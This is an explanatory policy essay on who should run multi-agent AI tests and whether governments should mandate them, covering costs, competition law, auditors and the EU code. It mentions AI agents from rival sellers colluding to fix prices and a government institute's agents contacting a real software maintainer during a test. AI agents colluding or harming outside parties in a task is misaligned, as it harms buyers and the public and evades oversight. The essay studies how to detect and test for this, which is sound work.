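Developers have the best access to their own models and could test them jointly. With 5 providers there are 10 pairs to test, and with 15 there are 105. At 1,140 runs per pair and €3 per run, the figures used for the purchasing team, testing all 105 pairs would cost about €360,000, which companies that train frontier models can afford. But 15 models also form 455 groups of three, and the results would go out of date whenever a developer replaced its model.

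Each developer could run its model on its own servers and exchange only messages with the others, so none would have to hand over its model. But the test transcripts would still reveal weaknesses, and a rival could use the transcripts to improve its own model. A neutral host could keep the full transcripts and give each developer only the parts it needs to fix its model.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that meet to test unreleased models might exchange launch plans, and an agreement to delay every model that fails could look like an agreement not to compete. The problem is worst when the test is about collusion, because a tester checking whether sellers' agents fix prices may need each seller's pricing instructions, which rivals shouldn't share with each other. A neutral host would help here too, provided it kept those instructions confidential.

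A deployer is the obvious tester when it controls every agent in a system, as the company with the purchasing team does. It knows which tasks matter and can use its past orders as test cases. It doesn't need secret information from rivals, so competition law is rarely a problem. But it usually can't inspect a model's internals, and a full test, at €24,000, may be too expensive for a small firm. Several small firms with similar systems could share the cost of testing a standard set-up, then each check only its own changes.

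When agents from different companies trade in a marketplace, the operator could require each agent to pass a test before entry. The operator can see all the transactions and impose conditions that no participant could impose on another. However, it may profit from the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. If it takes a 10 per cent commission and collusion raises a product's price from $10 to $14, it earns $1.40 per sale instead of $1. An outside body should therefore run the tests for collusion, or at least check them.

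Government institutes have no commercial stake in the result, and they can receive confidential information from several rival companies. But an institute needs companies' consent if it has no legal powers, and even with those powers it may lack staff. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended expanding the EU's AI safety unit to 100 people. They contrasted its recruitment with that of AISI, which has hired leading researchers although it has no regulation to enforce. Government tests can also cause harm, as when AISI's agents contacted a real software maintainer.

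Accredited auditors could add testing capacity, but their independence and access need rules. In Illinois, an auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor reasonably necessary materials, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But a developer can grant access only to its own model, so an auditor that wants to connect a second company's model needs that company's agreement too. Accreditation also requires a standard for judging the auditors' work, and no accepted standard exists yet for multi-agent tests.

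The EU code asks for independent evaluators too, but exempts a company if it can't find a qualified one or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The company can show this similarity partly by pointing to a similar architecture and benchmark results. But similar models are more likely to fail on the same cases, so a regulator concerned about correlated failures has more reason to test them together. The similarity exemption may still be reasonable for assessing the safety of a single model.

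Deployers could test systems they fully control, and marketplace operators could set entry tests under outside supervision. Government institutes or other neutral hosts could test combinations of models from different developers. Someone would still have to decide which combinations to test first, and model developers and cloud platforms could help by reporting which models companies most often use together.

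### Should governments require multi-agent tests?

The main argument for requiring joint tests is that companies have too little reason to run them voluntarily. A developer would pay for the test, but much of the benefit would go to other companies and the public. Sellers whose agents collude would lose money if a test exposed the collusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) noted that most risk management was still voluntary.

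Voluntary testing also leaves large gaps when a few companies refuse. Ten developers form 45 pairs. If three refuse, the other seven form only 21, so more than half of the pairs go untested. The companies that refuse may also be those that expect the worst results. A legal requirement would prevent this, and it could ease worries about competition law because developers would be following a public rule instead of making a private agreement.

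The first argument against requiring tests by law is that the methods are still unreliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn in their guidance that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use. They conclude that these limits make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If a law required a particular test now, companies might spend years training their agents to pass a test that predicts little. This risk is part of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

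A passed test could also give false assurance. If agents break no rules in 100 runs, their true violation rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 300 violations a month in a marketplace with 10,000 monthly deals. If the operator took the result as proof of safety and stopped monitoring, the test would have made the marketplace more dangerous.

Testing would cost small firms more relative to what their agents spend. A €24,000 test is minor for a company whose agents spend €10 million a month, but for one whose agents spend €5,000 a month, it equals almost five months of purchases. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small providers. But exempting every small deployer would be a mistake, because a thousand small firms that use the same model could all fail at once. A better rule would depend on what the agents can do and how many companies share the set-up. The supplier of a widely used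 set-up could then pay for the main test, and its customers would need only a short check.

These objections apply more strongly to a mandatory pass mark than to a duty to test and report. Governments could begin by requiring tests where agents can cause serious harm. They could have testers publish the model versions, the number of runs and the result of each case, but keep the test cases secret. That would produce some of the evidence that regulators now lack. Testing would still cost money, and readers could mistake a published result for a guarantee.

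Before setting a pass mark, a regulator could ask two laboratories to test the same group of agents independently. If one found violations in 2 per cent of runs and the other in 8 per cent, a company could meet a legal limit of 4 per cent by choosing the first laboratory.
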